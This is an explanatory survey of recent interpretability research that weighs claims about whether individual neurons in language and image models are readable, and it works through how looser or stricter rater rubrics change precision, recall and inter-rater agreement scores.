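Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-object task. The program based on Stander and colleagues' sets proved nothing about any of them. The program based on the new account proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but the average bound was only 50.4%, because the bound was near 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. Inspection showed that the new account didn't hold in a different 45 networks, where, for example, the vector $a$ sometimes differed from neuron to neuron. Without those 45, the average bound was 91.7%.

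Every network had the two properties that the earlier studies reported, even the ones that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain. A test that scored neurons against either property would have given a perfect score in every case and missed this gap in the explanation.

A bound of zero is weaker evidence than a high one. The researchers had to translate an informal explanation into a program, and they used the worst case wherever the sets left something open. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh. Their comparison therefore shows that the earlier account was incomplete, not that it was false. A high bound doesn't establish that an explanation is the only one, since another could give an equally good bound in the same time.

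Still, the proofs were more discriminating than the interventions Stander and colleagues had used to support their account. When Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which the account could not hold, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The main obstacle to using proofs more widely is scale. Even the faster program has to bound the deviation for every pair of inputs, and a language model has too many possible inputs to list.

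### Whether single neurons are readable

The cat-and-car neuron is probably the best-known example of polysemanticity. It belongs to InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, and responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, co-authored *Zoom In* (2020), which helped make the neuron famous. He now thinks the field misread it, and he argues in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026) that individual neurons are mostly readable.

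thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his account of the neuron. Cammarata looked at the familiar grid of images, asked what single thing they might show, and almost at once saw V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that round shapes inhibit it, and that a revision of the essay on 30 October says that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

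The two sides mostly agree about which images activate the neuron, but disagree about whether "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars". The pool tables and the dobermann are good evidence for "V shape", because "cats and cars" wouldn't predict them. But "V shape" could still be too broad, as "animal" was for the neuron that responded to pets. Ruling this out would require counting how often the neuron fails to activate on images that contain a V.

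Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixtures have a similar explanation. During training, a neuron's role spreads to related things, so a neuron for the letters "iy" comes to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". He calls this recursive generalization. Another neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. This combination looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

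The older literature has examples of neurons that are harder to explain with a single concept. Transformer Circuits Thread describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This doesn't contradict Cammarata's view of current models, because he expects neurons in larger models to respond to a narrower range of inputs.

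### What the 90% counts

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two poles, one for each sign. He estimates that about 90% of them do a single main job, in many cases along with minor related ones. About 7% combine two jobs that are related to each other, and he can't yet explain the other 2–4%.

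An auditor applying these categories has to decide at least two things. The first is how far to look into weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so it seems narrower if the auditor considers only its strongest responses. The second is what counts as one job, for instance whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. None of the three categories is for unrelated jobs, so an auditor would presumably classify a neuron that mixed two unrelated things as not yet understood, or as having one job if the auditor found a broad enough description.

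Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on such thresholds and says he included it because early reviewers wanted a rough number. He considers the reason things share a neuron much more important.

Many readers nevertheless compared the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that his earlier project at OpenAI had found interpretable in 2023, a figure that matches GPT-4's 5,203 successful explanations for GPT-2 XL. That test measured how well a short text predicted a neuron's activations, while the new audit counts how many jobs a pole has. A neuron with a single subtle job could easily fail the earlier test but pass the audit.

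Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison, in which Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools and judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. The sampling error is only about two percentage points, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% reflects better tools and a different criterion, though the figures can't show how much each contributed.

| Source | Model | Criterion | Result |
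|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Description captures over half the variance | 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, reported by Hindustan Times | GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% of 500 neurons |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One main job | About 90% of poles |

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him. He also doubted that readable neurons would add up to a complete explanation, since a neuron might act quite differently in combination with others.

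This dispute is partly about the level of description. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Cammarata as saying that monosemanticity is "almost the wrong question", and that one should ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out. Someone who asks this may accept a neuron as readable even if the texts that activate it have little in common.

### The technical paper and the replies

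The promised technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and used a different criterion. They traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then sorted the neuron's firings into modes, which are groups with a similar computational function. Most neurons had a single mode or one mode with by far the largest causal effect, but the researchers say that some are genuinely polysemantic. The paper therefore supports the general claim but does not confirm the 90% figure.

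The paper is stronger evidence than the audit because it tests how well descriptions predict neurons' behavior. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, as it was for the earlier interpretability scores. In one of two harder tests, simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. In the other, AI agents could use the descriptions to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

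In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. A rater who saw only the inputs might well call this neuron polysemantic, while a rater who saw the output would say it has one function. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

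Other replies questioned how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised the work but pointed out that nobody knows whether the techniques apply to commercial models with unpublished architectures.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested a claim about sparsity instead. Tigges and colleagues had switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the parts of the model that it selects for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They had left alone another part that is always active. When inneratom-ai included it, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

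They then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are cleaner if "clean" means that a model uses a small share of its neurons, but much less clean if it means that a person has few neurons to read for each token. Neither figure shows whether each neuron has a single function, and inneratom-ai have announced a separate labelling study of the 90% claim.

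### How a looser rubric changes a score

Suppose a researcher tests methods for finding neurons with a single meaning, using a rater's labels as the reference. The layer has ten neurons. A strict rater accepts neurons 1 to 4, and a loose rater accepts neurons 1 to 8. Method A returns neurons 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, while method B returns neurons 1, 2, 3 and 10.

| | Strict reference | Loose reference |
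|---|---|---|
| Precision, method A | 3/6 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Precision, method B | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Recall, method A | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Recall, method B | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

Method B has higher precision than method A under the strict rubric but lower precision under the loose one. A looser rubric that only adds neurons to the reference cannot lower precision, but it can raise or lower recall.

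The chance level also changes with the reference. Returning all ten neurons gives a precision of 0.4 against the strict reference and 0.8 against the loose one. If 90% of poles in a real model belonged to the reference, picking poles at random would give an expected precision of 0.9, so a paper that reported 0.92 would have shown very little improvement over chance.

### Agreement between raters

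Comparing two people's labels for the same neurons is one way to measure how much a rubric leaves to judgement. Raw agreement is misleading when most neurons fall into one category, so Cohen's kappa is more useful here, as it was for comparing circuits.

For example, suppose two raters each label 100 neurons and each decide that 90 have one main job. Both say that 86 of the neurons have one main job and that 6 others don't, so their raw agreement is 92%. Raters who gave the same number of each label at random would agree on 82% on average, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.56. Of the 14 neurons that at least one rater labeled as lacking a single main job, both raters gave that label to only 6. A reference for polysemantic neurons would therefore be much less reliable than one for single-job neurons, even though both come from the same labels.

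If 3% of poles are hard to understand, a random sample of 100 contains about three, and changing one label could move kappa a lot. A study of the 90% claim should therefore include extra neurons that look mixed, and correct for this oversampling when estimating the overall share.

High agreement would show that people can apply a rubric consistently, but it wouldn't answer Nanda's objection. Two people who have learned to accept "V shape" as one meaning will agree about the cat-and-car neuron, and someone who considers the rubric too loose will still reject their label. Having the same raters apply a strict and a loose rubric to the same neurons would be more informative, because it would show how much of the dispute comes from the definition and how much from different readings of the evidence.

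### Scoring against a disputed reference

The most transparent option is to score a method against each reference separately and report the range. In the example, A's precision is 0.50 to 0.83 and B's is 0.75 under both rubrics. Readers can see that the comparison depends on the rubric, and can use the score from the rubric that suits their purpose. If the references differ only in a threshold, such as the weakest activation considered, a plot of the score at many thresholds is better.

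Another option is to give each component a weight $w_j$, the share of raters who accept it. If $R$ is the set of components that a method returned,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{j\in R}w_j}{|R|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{\sum_{j\in R}w_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

With one strict and one loose rater, neurons 1 to 4 have a weight of 1, neurons 5 to 8 have a weight of 0.5, and the other two have a weight of 0. Method A has a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.67, while method B has a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.50. These weights are sensible if the raters use the same definition and sometimes make mistakes, because a neuron that most of them accept is more likely to belong in the reference. If they use different definitions, the weights mostly reflect how many raters of each kind took part. Adding two more loose raters would raise A's precision to 0.75 without any new evidence about the neurons.

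Weighting the references also makes little sense when they are rival decompositions. In the compressed-computation dispute, one reference for the output matrix had 100 components and the other had one. Giving each half the weight would describe a decomposition that neither side believes in, so a separate score for each reference is the only reasonable choice there.

For the group networks, a researcher could have scored the neurons against both earlier accounts and found perfect agreement with each. That result would have hinted that the accounts were compatible, but researchers had to look for what both had left out to explain how the neurons combine.
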